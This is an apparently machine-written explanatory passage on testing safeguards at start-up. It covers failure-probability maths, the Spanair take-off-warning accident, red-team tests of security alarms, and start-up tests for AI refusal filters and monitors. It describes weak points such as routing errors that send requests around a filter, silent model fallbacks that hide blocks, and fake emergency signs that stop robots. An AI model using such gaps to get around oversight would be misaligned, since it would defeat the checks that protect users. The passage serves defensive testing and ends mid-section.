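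A coding agent often runs in a folder of code that someone else wrote, and the folder may contain its own settings for the agent. Anthropic does not let these project settings turn off the sandbox's file limits. If an administrator uses the organisation's managed settings to disable retries outside the sandbox, the program also ignores any project settings that would loosen the sandbox. An operator who builds a start gate should likewise let administrator settings override project settings, and should keep the gate's settings where neither the agent nor the project can change them.

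### When stopping is dangerous

If a start-up self-test fails, the system can usually stay off safely, and the only consequence is a delay. Equipment that people need at once is an exception. Keeping an emergency cooling pump off because it failed its self-test could cause the accident the pump was there to prevent.

For such equipment, the operator should test early enough to repair or replace it before anyone needs it. If the pump is needed before then, it may be right to start it despite the failed test. The operator has to decide this in advance, because the person on duty will have little time to weigh the risks. ISO 13849-1 similarly allows a warning in place of a safe state, but only at the lower grades and only where a safe state is impracticable.

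Stopping a system that is already running can take several steps. When Fireye's burner loses its flame, the control closes the fuel valves, keeps the fan running for a while to clear unburnt gas from the chamber, and then locks out.

An AI agent may also need an orderly stop. If a monitor fails while an agent is moving records from one database to another, killing the agent could leave half the records in each. The launcher could block new tasks but let the agent finish or undo the current batch, with a person approving each command. An orderly stop is unnecessary at the start of a session because the agent has not yet changed anything and can stay off.

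If the gate blocks every action, a robot may be left holding a heavy load above someone. AuthGuard-R has an emergency controller that is separate from the language model and is in the part of the system its designers trust. A designer can give such a controller a few fixed actions, such as braking or lowering the load, that remain available when the gate blocks everything else.

The emergency actions should do little harm if someone triggers them falsely. Chepuri and Srivastava describe attackers who use fake warnings to keep a robot stopped or send it back to base, so a printed sign that reads "emergency" should not be enough to trigger these actions. The emergency actions also need their own start-up test. Without one, a fault in the emergency controller would stay hidden until the gate had refused every other action and the robot needed that controller.

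## Calculating what a pass is worth and when it expires

A pass shows that the safeguard stopped a known-bad input at the time of the test. The safeguard may break an hour later, or it may already have a fault the test cannot detect. Safety engineers account for both possibilities by calculating the average probability that a safeguard is broken when a dangerous situation arises. They developed the calculation for equipment such as valves, sensors and relays. It does not transfer directly to software, but it shows how much a test's coverage matters compared with its frequency.

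### From a failure rate to a probability

The calculation starts with the rate of dangerous hidden failures, λ (lambda). Engineers estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the hours of operation. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices run for ten years, about 66 million hours in total, and have 14 dangerous failures. That is a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in just under five million hours.

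A safeguard that fails ten times as often, at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, would run for about 57 years on average before failing. If the failure rate λ is constant, the probability that the safeguard has failed within *t* hours of its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. This is very close to λt as long as λt is small (Green and Bell use 0.1 as the limit). After one year, or 8,760 hours, the formula gives 1.74% and λt gives 1.75%.

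Suppose a yearly test reveals every hidden failure and someone repairs the safeguard at once. The probability of a hidden failure is zero just after each test and rises in an almost straight line until the next one. If T is the time between tests, the probability reaches about λT just before the next test and averages about λT/2. In this example, the average is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088. If a dangerous situation arises at a random time, the safeguard has a little less than a 1 in 100 chance of being broken.

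The assumption of a constant failure rate ignores wear, which makes old parts fail more often. The calculation also assumes a perfect test and a repair that leaves the equipment as good as new. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a perfect test takes place under the same conditions as a real demand, reveals every dangerous hidden failure and causes no new ones. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes realistic enough.

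The formula also leaves out repair time. If a plant keeps running during a three-day repair, the average rises by λ × 72 hours, or about 0.00014. A start gate avoids this increase because the guarded system stays off until the repaired safeguard has passed its test.

### Failures the test cannot reveal

Most tests miss some failures. If C is the test coverage, the test can reveal failures that occur at a rate of Cλ, and it misses those that occur at a rate of (1 − C)λ. The missed failures stay hidden until a real emergency exposes them or someone replaces or completely overhauls the safeguard. If L is the time until then, usually the service life, the average probability becomes:

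CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

The first term covers failures that the next test will detect, which stay hidden for half the test interval on average. The second covers failures that the test will never detect, which accumulate over the whole service life. The table applies the formula to the same safeguard with a service life of 15 years, or 131,400 hours.

| Test | Failures the test can reveal | Failures it cannot reveal | Average probability that the safeguard is broken |
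|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 100% coverage | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.0088 |
| Yearly, 70% coverage | 0.0061 | 0.0394 | 0.046 |
| Daily, 70% coverage | 0.00002 | 0.0394 | 0.039 |

Lowering the coverage from 100% to 70% makes the result about five times worse. Testing daily instead of yearly then recovers very little of that loss, for the same reason that hourly partial-travel tests helped little in HSE's valve example.

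The probability of a failure that the test cannot reveal rises steadily, reaching about 7.6% by the end of the fifteenth year, nearly twice its average over the whole period. A complete overhaul every three years would help far more than extra tests. Combined with the daily test, it would bring the average down to about 0.8%.

Engineers compare such figures with the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For safeguards that are seldom needed, level 1 covers average probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which covers 0.00001 to 0.0001. The safeguard with the perfect yearly test falls in the level 2 range, and both versions with 70% coverage fall in the level 1 range. To reach level 2 over 15 years without an overhaul, a yearly test would need about 99% coverage and a daily test just over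 92%.

A probability in the right range is not enough to claim the level. *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016) explains that the calculation covers only random hardware failures. The related standard for process plants also requires a minimum amount of redundancy, partly to compensate for design flaws.

These ranges also do not suit safeguards that face constant demands, which engineers normally rate by dangerous failures per hour. A filter on a public chatbot may receive forbidden requests every day, so its developer should not claim a safety integrity level by looking up an average probability in these ranges.

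### Where a coverage figure comes from

To estimate coverage, engineers list the ways the equipment can fail and ask which the test would reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen do this for a partial-travel test of a shutdown valve. They take each failure's share from industry records and expert judgement. The last column below shows that share multiplied by the chance that the test reveals the failure.

| Failure of the valve | Share of dangerous hidden failures | Chance that the test reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
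|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts to move but does not close fully | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts to move too late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Moves too slowly | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 64.8%, but the test may also report a wrong result. Rausand and Lundteigen therefore use a checklist to score how far engineers can trust the test. Its items include whether the engineers have defined what counts as success and whether the test measures the valve's actual movement. The test in their example scores 0.89, which reduces the coverage to about 58%.

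A developer can use the same method for a filter or monitor, replacing the valve's list of failures with the one from the design stage. The shares would be much less certain, since the developer would probably have to guess most of them, but even a rough estimate would show which omissions from the test matter. If the developer thinks a third of hidden failures would affect only the phone app, a test that uses only the website can have at most about 67% coverage.

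Equipment with higher test coverage can still have more undetected failures. exida, a safety consultancy that estimates coverage by examining a product part by part, compares two similar products, each with 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. The first product's automatic diagnostics detect 10 of these, and a manual test reveals 72 of the other 90, so the test has 80% coverage and misses 18. The second product's diagnostics detect 90, and the same manual test reveals 2 of the other 10, so the test has only 20% coverage but misses just 8. An operator comparing two safeguards should therefore look at the rate of failures that remain hidden as well as the test's coverage.

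Safety engineers doubt claims of 100% coverage partly because a complete test is often impractical or dangerous, as Gabriel and colleagues point out. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, gives typical coverage of 95% to 99% for the logic that makes the decision, but only 50% to 95% for valves. Even closing a valve completely may not reveal every dangerous fault.

A small shortfall in coverage can have a large effect. In one of Green and Bell's examples, a yearly test of a device has 90% coverage. Over ten years, the device's average probability of being broken is nearly twice what it would be with a perfect test. Claiming 100% coverage removes the second term of the formula, which was by far the larger term in both examples with 70% coverage.

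Coverage also determines how much a single pass should reassure the operator. Suppose a filter has a 5% chance of being broken before the test, and a working filter always passes. After a pass, the chance that the filter is broken falls to about 1.6% if coverage is 70%, but only to about 4% if coverage is 20%. If the filter's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a single pass is weaker evidence, and the tester needs several attempts.

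### The take-off warning in Madrid

An engineer can rearrange the formula to choose a test interval. If a test is perfect, λT/2 stays below 0.01 as long as T is less than 0.02 ÷ λ. For the safeguard in the example, that is 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. Cost is a reason not to test much more often than necessary. Green and Bell describe a plant where each test costs about £137,550, nearly all of it in lost production.

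However, a calculated interval does not account for what has happened to the equipment since the last test. An accident in Madrid showed why this matters.

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid-Barajas Airport with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable parts of the wing provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft stalled almost immediately, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. The official investigation report, CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), found that the crew had not set the flaps and slats and had missed several chances to notice. The aircraft's warning system should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but it did not.

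Spanair's manual required crews to test the warning only before the first flight of the day. That flight left Barcelona at 8:55. The accident flight, which crashed at 14:24, was the aircraft's second of the day, so the manual did not require the crew to test the warning before it. Before takeoff, the pilots had taxied towards the runway and turned back because a temperature probe was overheating. Mechanics cut the power to the probe's heater, and the aircraft set out again.

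In 1987 another MD-82 crashed in Detroit after taking off with its flaps and slats in the wrong position, and its warning had no electrical power. The manufacturer then advised airlines to test the warning before every flight. By 2008 the manufacturer's operating manual called for a test before the first flight of the day and on "through flights", but did not define that term. CIAIAC looked at five other European airlines with similar aircraft, and three tested the warning before each flight.

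The investigators could not establish why the warning stayed silent. They examined a relay that tells several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground. If the whole relay wrongly signals that the aircraft is flying, the probe's heater comes on and the take-off warning switches off. In the relay from the wreckage, the contacts for the heater had at some point fused together, which could explain the overheating. But tests showed that this fault would not have affected the warning. The warning could also have failed in other ways that gave the crew no sign.

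A test before the accident flight might therefore not have revealed the fault. CIAIAC concluded that such a test could have revealed it, or would at least have improved the chances. A fault that appeared between the test and take-off would still have gone unnoticed. After the Detroit accident, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had acknowledged the same limit. It considered a full check before take-off practically impossible but still recommended testing before each flight.

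There is better evidence that the test can find real faults. Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the aircraft type, knew of 13 cases between 2000 and 2008 in which the warning failed its pre-flight test and replacing the relay fixed the problem.

When a test is run can matter as much as how often. The aircraft's recorder recorded six episodes of probe overheating on the ground between 18 and 20 August, none of them before the first flight of a day. If an intermittent fault in the warning had followed the same pattern, a test before the first flight would have missed it every time.

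With the failure rate from the earlier example, a perfect daily test gives an average of only 0.000024, so the formula alone would give little reason to test before every flight. The reason to test more often is what can happen between flights, such as a mechanic switching something off.

CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) describes an MD-83 that took off from Lanzarote in June 2007 with its flaps and slats retracted. During overnight work in Madrid, maintenance staff had opened a circuit breaker to check some lights and had not closed it again. The open breaker made the take-off warning behave as if the aircraft were already flying, so it could not sound. A test of the warning would have failed, but the crew skipped it in Madrid the next morning and again in Lanzarote. After take-off, the aircraft rolled about 60 degrees to each side before the pilots regained control and landed safely.

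In October 2008, two months after the Madrid accident, the European Aviation Safety Agency required the test before every flight for this family of aircraft. The FAA only issued a safety alert that pointed to the manufacturer's recommendation. CIAIAC asked the FAA to make the test mandatory. The FAA replied that Boeing's manual already included an instruction to test the warning before each flight, and CIAIAC judged this reply unsatisfactory. Such an instruction had not been enough at Spanair, because airlines could write their own procedures.

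CIAIAC also recommended that the regulators change the design rules so that no single failure could disable a take-off warning, or so that crews would get a clear indication when it had failed. The FAA declined, arguing that losing the warning does not by itself prevent a safe flight. That is true if the pilots have set the flaps correctly, but the purpose of the warning is to alert them when they have not.

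CIAIAC also recommended that mechanics or pilots test the warning whenever the probe overheated on the ground, because the probe's heater and the warning share a relay. In July 2009, a Spanair crew in Palma de Mallorca noticed the same overheating, remembered the accident and tested the warning, which failed. The test had detected the fault, but no start gate kept the aircraft on the ground. The crew checked the flaps and slats themselves, recorded the fault and flew to Barcelona.

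### When a pass on software expires

Software does not wear out, so a filter will not develop a fault through age alone if nothing in it or its surroundings changes. Most of the software failures described so far came from a change or a mistake in the original set-up. For example, the commit scanner failed when a session used a different copy of Python, and ActPlane could not load on some versions of the operating system's kernel.

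Developers therefore cannot estimate λ for such faults as they would for a valve. They rarely have hundreds of identical copies running for years under the same conditions, and each new version may fail in a new way, so counting changes makes more sense than counting hours.

Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking the safeguard unnoticed, and a company makes 20 changes a month. With one perfect test a month, the chance that the safeguard is broken rises to about 18% just before the test. If the company instead runs a perfect test after every change, before the system goes back into use, it finds each fault before the fault can do harm.

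Coverage still limits what frequent tests can achieve. If the test after each change has 70% coverage, 0.3% of changes introduce a fault that it misses. After a year with 240 changes, the chance that at least one such fault is present is about 51%, unless something else has revealed it. With 95% coverage, the chance is about 11%. The company therefore needs an occasional broader test as well as the quick one.

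A pass should expire as soon as anything changes that could affect the safeguard. The table lists the main events.

| Event | What a new test has to show |
|---|---|
| The AI model changes, or a model inside the filter or monitor does | The safeguard still recognises plain cases, and the system still obeys its verdicts |
| Someone changes the policy, a threshold or the log-only setting | The safeguard enforces the current rules |
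| The system gains a new route, such as an app, a tool server or a group of users with separate access | Actions by that route reach the safeguard |
| Someone updates a package, the operating system or the container | The safeguard still loads and blocks |
| Someone switches off a protection for maintenance, debugging or an override | The protection is on again |
| The system moves to another machine or starts from a backup | The copy has the current safeguard and settings |
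| Someone repairs the safeguard | The repair worked |
| A fault appears in a part that the safeguard shares with other functions | The shared part still works for the safeguard |
| A key, certificate or licence expires, or someone renews it | The safeguard can still reach the services it needs |

A start gate can enforce most of these expiry rules by storing a record of the tested configuration with each pass. The record should include the list of routes and the versions of the model, policy and software packages. If the current configuration differs from the record, the gate should require a new test. A system that runs for months also needs a test after each change, because a start-up test will not detect later changes.

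A company that provides a model or filter over the internet can change it without telling the operator, and a colleague may change a setting without recording it. A scheduled test limits how long any resulting fault can stay hidden. If the fault can appear at any time and the test can reveal it, a daily test will find it after half a day on average and a monthly test after about two weeks.

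## Testing safeguards that raise an alarm

The take-off warning in the Madrid accident could only have alerted the pilots, who would have had to stop the take-off themselves. Fire detectors, intrusion alarms and many AI monitors also report a danger that someone else has to stop. A test that ends when the alarm goes off does not check the response that prevents the harm.

### From an event to an action

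An alarm works only if five steps succeed: the system records an event, a rule or model flags it as dangerous, an alert goes out, a person sees the alert, and that person takes the right action in time. If each step succeeds nine times in ten and failures are independent, the alarm works about 59% of the time.

If a test gets no response, any of the five links may have failed, so the tester should look for evidence at each one.

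| Link | Evidence that it worked | Time to note |
|---|---|---|
| Event recorded | The log contains the test event, with the right machine and user | When the entry appears |
| Rule matched | The detection tool marks the event as dangerous, for the right reason | When the match appears |
| Alert sent | The alert reaches the screen or phone of the person on duty | When it arrives |
| Alert seen | The person opens the alert and can say what it reports | When the person opens it |
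| Right action in time | The danger has ended, for example because a stolen account no longer works | When the danger ends |

The test should measure all times with synchronised clocks, starting when the tester carries out the forbidden action. The deadline for responding depends on how fast the harm happens. If a thief needs 20 minutes to copy a customer database, the safeguard fails when nobody opens the alert for half an hour, even if it was sent within one minute. A second person on duty might shorten that delay, but faster software would not.

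When one link fails, the tester should score the later ones as untested. If the rule never matched, for example, nobody received an alert, so their response wasn't tested. The tester can then send an alert by hand to test the remaining links, and repeat the whole test after the repair.

### Harmless attacks on live networks

Computer security teams test their alarms with injected attacks. The tester picks a technique that real intruders use, removes the harmful part, and carries out the rest on the working network. For example, the tester can steal made-up records instead of real ones, or run simulated ransomware that doesn't encrypt any files. A few trusted people know about the test, but the staff who watch for alerts do not. Afterwards the tester removes whatever the test left behind, such as new accounts.

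The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes a three-month test at a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure. A red team broke into the network quietly, then took 13 actions meant to provoke a response. For each action, CISA listed which tools should detect it and what the staff should do next.

Ten of the 13 actions drew no reported reaction. These included creating accounts with full control of the network and transferring a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine. But the organisation interrupted a mass collection of account information and isolated the computer involved. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four users reported the simulated ransomware.

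The organisation's strong protection against break-ins evidently did not guarantee that its alarms would work. CISA described its security as mature, and the red team could not crack any of the 610 service-account passwords it obtained.

A later assessment, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), shows that alarms can fail at different stages. The organisation had an alert for new accounts with full control of the network, but somebody had disabled it. After the red team's test revealed this, the organisation switched the alert on and the team repeated the action that should trigger it. This time the organisation's contacts sent back a screenshot of the alert. The second test showed that the alert now reached the monitoring screen, but not that an analyst would have acted on it on an ordinary day.

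Earlier in the same assessment, security software had blocked a malicious file from a phishing email and raised an alert that nobody read. In another test, staff blocked suspicious traffic but apparently never identified the workstation that was sending it. A web proxy probably stopped the red team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of mock data, but the team succeeded after splitting the data into 100-megabyte blocks. The organisation correctly cut off the red team's access to that machine, but only hours later, after the data had left.

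An alarm can also depend on people outside the security team. Of nine users who saw the simulated ransomware, only two reported it, and five probably just restarted their computers. The two reports were enough for the security staff to find every affected machine. If several people see the same danger, the alarm can still work when some of them don't report it.

CISA's red team could not see everything the organisation did in response, and it had no white team (neutral observers who score a test). Some events with no known response may therefore have had one that nobody reported.

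The inspector general of the US Department of the Interior reduced this uncertainty by watching the department's security logs and incident records during the tests. Its report, *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), describes more than 100 attempts in one week to copy personal records out of a cloud system. The testers worked on a copy of the system with the same security controls. They used fictitious records in valid formats, so that a working detector would treat them as real.

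The department's tools blocked none of the testers' attempts to steal records, and its analysts noticed none, even though the testers stopped trying to avoid detection in the last one to set off a response. In total, the testers took more than 30 million fictitious records. The department had never carried out the required regular tests of these controls. An attempt as obvious as the last one would have made a good known-bad input for a start-up test before the system opened.

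Other alarms and blocks in the same department worked. When the testers imitated an infected computer trying to contact known malware servers, the department or CISA blocked all of the dozens of attempts. In 2022 the inspector general had also found that the department detected and responded properly to simulated attacks on its public-facing systems (Nextgov, *Interior's Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds*, 2022). A tester therefore needs to simulate each kind of attack that matters separately.

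### Why people miss rare threats

People who review alarms or images rarely see a real threat, which makes them more likely to miss one. In an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites these figures and lists later studies that found the same effect in searches of mammograms, baggage images and road scenes.

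*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices, so experience may offer little protection.

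The size of the shift is less certain, because effects tended to be larger in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias. Most of the experiments also placed targets in 2% to 5% of images, while real threats in baggage are far rarer. The participants searched pictures, so the results are only indirect evidence about analysts who read security alerts.

### Weapons that exist only on the screen

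Many airports use threat image projection to show screeners threats more often. The software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, then learns that the weapon was not real. The system also records the screener's hit rate, which is the share of projected threats they detect. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

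Controlled experiments suggest that inserted targets improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one experiment with 81 people, adding 50 trials with a known target raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%.

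The gain depended on which target the experimenters inserted. Detection of the letter used in 80% of the inserted trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the small rise for the other letter could have been due to chance. In another experiment, all the inserted targets were the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. If the same is true of baggage, an airport that projects mostly guns may do little to help screeners detect bombs. But letters have much simpler shapes than weapons, and in an earlier experiment with guns and knives, inserting weapons helped even when they differed from those in the ordinary trials.

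Newly trained US airport screeners also got better at detecting weapons after seeing more of them, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They examined five sets of bags, with many weapons in the fourth set and few in the others. The improvement in the fourth set carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the set with many weapons came late.

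Inserting targets can increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but false alarms were too rare in their task to test this well. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

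Becker and colleagues recommend telling people about every inserted target they miss. This seems to conflict with Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every trial made people readier to answer "nothing there". That is probably because, when threats are rare, feedback on every image mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback on inserted threats alone makes threats seem more common. Threat image projection gives feedback only on inserted threats, since nobody can tell a screener about a real weapon that everyone missed.

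### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, an official tries to get a real or imitation weapon through the checkpoint. Airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a 2015 internal US Department of Homeland Security test, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. By contrast, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% for projected threats at one European airport.

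These figures come from different countries and different tests. Threat image projection tests only the screener's decision about a weapon already visible on the screen. A covert test can also fail because the tester carried the item on the body, where the baggage X-ray cannot reveal it, or because a screener stopped the bag but the colleague who searched it found nothing. The 95% figure does not show at which stage the failures occurred.

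Projected weapons may also be easier to detect than weapons that someone has tried to hide. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After a correction for the large number of missed threats in the sample, 34% of the images looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would put them, such as on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overestimates detection of real threats. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

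An airport needs both kinds of test. Software can project thousands of threat images a year and show whether a particular screener or type of weapon needs attention. Covert tests are too laborious for that, but they can reveal a failure anywhere between the entrance and the gate. US performance data from threat image projection are classified, so outsiders cannot compare the two measures at the same airports.

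### Running tests on people at work

**Telling staff afterwards.** In one CISA programme, the red team first attacks without notice, then works with the organisation's staff to fix what it found (CISA, 2024). At one federal agency, the team stayed on the network for five months before telling the security staff, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. Waiting that long helps show how long an intruder could go unnoticed, but it also delays repairs. For a single test alert, the tester can tell staff as soon as the response deadline has passed. The tester should show them the result for each link before anyone blames the person on duty, because that person could not have seen an alert that somebody had disabled.

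**Keeping tests out of the statistics.** If a company injects 50 attacks a year and has five real incidents, someone reading its records could conclude that it is under constant attack and that its staff respond well. The tester should keep a private register of the time, machine and technique of each injection, and remove the matching incidents from the totals after staff close them. A visible "test" label would be simpler, but staff would then know which alerts they could ignore, and an attacker who learned the label could put it on a real attack.

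Staff who know about the tests may assume that a real alarm is another test. They should treat every alarm as real until one of the few people with access to the register confirms that it was a test. Security teams call this check deconfliction. CISA explains that events the red team did not cause may indicate a real intruder.

The person with the register also has to step in before a test causes harm. In the assessment CISA published in November 2024, stopping the red team would have required shutting down a critical server, which would have caused downtime for hundreds of systems. When a response would be that disruptive, staff can state what they would do and get the shutdown approved, and the tester can then end the exercise. The score should record that nobody tested the shutdown itself.

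**Staff may learn what test items look like.** Screeners may start looking for flaws in the projected images instead of weapons. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray had an unrealistic feature, compared with 8% of those with a threat in a bag. They recommend projecting more threats into bags, but still some into trays so that screeners keep checking trays. In network tests, the tester can vary the machine, the account and the hour, because analysts will soon recognise an attack that always comes from the same computer on Monday morning.

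### What a start gate can require

Before a system with an alarm starts, the start-up gate can require a test of every step from the triggering event to the human response. The launcher causes a harmless but clearly forbidden event in the same place that real events occur. It then checks that the event was logged, that it matched the alert rule and that the alert was delivered, and waits for the person on duty to respond. The test also needs to include an ordinary action that should raise no alert.

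Clicking "acknowledge" is weak evidence that a person has read the alert, and some systems can acknowledge alerts automatically. The gate can require the person to enter a detail that appears only in the alert, such as which file the test event tried to open. It can also require them to stop a dummy session with the control they would use in an emergency, and then check that the session has ended.

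If a system started 20 times a day and required operators to answer a test alarm each time, they would soon answer without thinking. The gate can instead test the automatic links at every start and require a human response once per shift. It should also require a new response whenever the person on duty or the way of contacting them changes.

Staff expect the test at launch, so even a careful response then doesn't show whether they would notice an alert at three in the morning, among hundreds of others. To find that out, the tester has to inject attacks without warning and at random times. To show with 95% confidence that the chain from alert to response works at least 95% of the time, the tester needs 59 successes in a row. With one injection in each of three daily shifts, that takes about 20 days.

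The result applies to the kinds of attack the tester injected and to staff who receive test alerts regularly. If the injections stop, threats become rare again and detection may get worse, so the tests should continue as long as the system runs. When an injection fails, the gate should withdraw permission to run until someone has repaired the broken link and a new test alert has led to the right action.

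## Testing refusal filters and AI monitors at deployment

A working shutdown valve closes every time it gets the signal, but a refusal filter built on a language model may block a request today and miss the same request tomorrow. Even a filter that is working properly misses some forbidden requests. Another company often runs the filter, so the operator can judge it only by the responses that come back. A start-up test for a filter or an AI monitor therefore needs a pass mark, and the tester has to know in advance which responses count as a block.

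### A procedure for a refusal filter

Suppose the company behind the chemistry tutor wants to release a new version to students. The tester has a private marker, 20 requests the filter should refuse, and a similar but harmless request to match each one.

1. List every route by which a student's question can reach the model, such as the web page, the phone app and the servers in each region. Record the versions of the model, the filter and the policy.
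2. Open a test account with the same permissions as a student's. Send the marker by every route, then a copy with one character changed. The filter must stop every marker and let through every altered copy.
3. Send the 40 requests in random order through the student's page, each in a new conversation.
4. For each request, read both the student's page and the filter's record. A forbidden request counts as stopped only if the filter stopped it and no usable part of the recipe reached the page.
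5. Open the new version if the filter stopped at least 17 of the 20 forbidden requests and let through at least 19 of the 20 harmless ones. Otherwise keep it closed.

The new conversations matter because, on Anthropic's service, one refusal can cause the next. A tester who sent all 40 requests in one conversation could record 20 correct blocks and 20 false ones from a single decision by the filter.

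If the marker gets through only on the phone app, the company can close the app and open the web page. If the filter stops every marker but only 12 of the 20 requests, the connection works and the fault is in the classifier or its policy. The company can return to the previous version, but that version has to pass the test again, since the two may share a part that has changed. After a repair, the tester should use new requests, because the engineers have seen the old ones and may have fixed only those.

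### When another company hosts the filter

When Anthropic's classifiers block a request, the service returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's documentation, so a test script that looks for error messages will miss the block. In a batch of requests, the service marks a refused request as "succeeded". In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can have the same stop reason as a turn that ended normally, so the script also has to check a second field.

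| What comes back | What probably happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful response, stop reason "refusal" | The classifier stopped the answer | Stopped |
| Error with code 400 | The input failed a validation check | Invalid, so correct the input and send it again |
| Ordinary text that declines to help | The model refused by itself | A miss if the filter reads requests, inconclusive if it reads only answers |
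| Answer from a different model | The classifier stopped the first model and the service passed the request on | Stopped, if the record confirms the switch |
| Nothing before the deadline | Unknown | Invalid, and a failed test if it keeps happening |

The result in the third row does not show whether the filter works, because a filter that reads only answers has nothing to block when the model declines. The tester has to replace inconclusive requests until there are 20 clear results, which gets harder as models become better at refusing. If the model declines every request, the tester can ask the provider for another way to trigger the filter or, if the company runs the filter itself, feed a recorded harmful answer to an isolated copy.

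Switching to another model can hide a block. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's announcement that when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead and the user receives a notice. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Fable 5 also launched with a safety fallback that users could not see. Developers objected, partly because the silent substitution broke their measuring tools, and Anthropic made the fallback visible within 48 hours. Until then, an outside tester could not have told whether the block was working.

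Providers may also filter some customers less strictly than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage filter. A fast classifier identifies conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then checks whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. Verified security professionals can get permission to receive answers that the filter withholds from everyone else. If a tester had that permission, a working filter would seem to fail, and the tester would have to repeat the test from an ordinary account.

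The two stages also affect which near neighbours to use. A request for a cake recipe would probably reach only the topic classifier. A question about securing a home router should also reach the reasoning model, and so test whether that model lets harmless questions through.

Repeated testing can change the result. Twenty requests for malware from one account look like the start of an attack, and OpenAI may respond by applying stricter blocking to the account, suspending it or banning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model itself can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. A test account that sends forbidden requests every day may therefore face a stricter filter than ordinary users do, and the test may keep passing after the ordinary filter has failed. The operator should agree on the test with the provider beforehand and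 ask for an account that keeps the standard settings.

The operator cannot repair a hosted filter that fails the start-up test. The launcher should keep the feature disabled while the provider investigates, unless the operator has a second filter of its own that passes the same test.

### Regions, routes and model updates

One model can have many installations. Anthropic serves Claude through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three kinds of chip, according to snowan in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One was a routing error that affected more requests after a change in load balancing. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes another bug so erratic that the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. These bugs did not affect the safeguards, but a similar routing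 error could send some requests around a filter.

Suppose one request in ten takes a route with no filter. A single marker would miss this fault 90% of the time. If the tester sends 29 markers that the system routes independently, the chance that at least one takes the unfiltered route is 95%, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. A working filter stops the marker every time, so the test fails if even one marker gets through. The 20 ordinary requests are much worse at finding this fault. The fault would lower a 95% catch rate to 85.5%, and the filter would still stop 17 or more of the 20 about two times in three.

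Adding up results across regions can hide a missing filter. If the company sends two requests to each of ten regions and one region has no filter, the other 18 requests can still produce at least 17 blocks. With a 95% catch rate, this happens 77% of the time. Each region therefore needs its own result, which is why the procedure sends the marker by every route.

The operator can run a new model beside the old one, test it before it has any users, and then move users across. If the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the operator should choose that over a name that always points to the newest one. The classifiers around a fixed version may still change, so the test also has to run on a schedule. If the service passes refused requests to a second model, the operator should also repeat the test when that model changes.

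### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should let nearly every healthy filter through and stop nearly every broken one. The binomial formula shows how well a given mark does this. If a filter stops each input with probability *p*, and the inputs are independent, it stops exactly *k* out of *n* with probability

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

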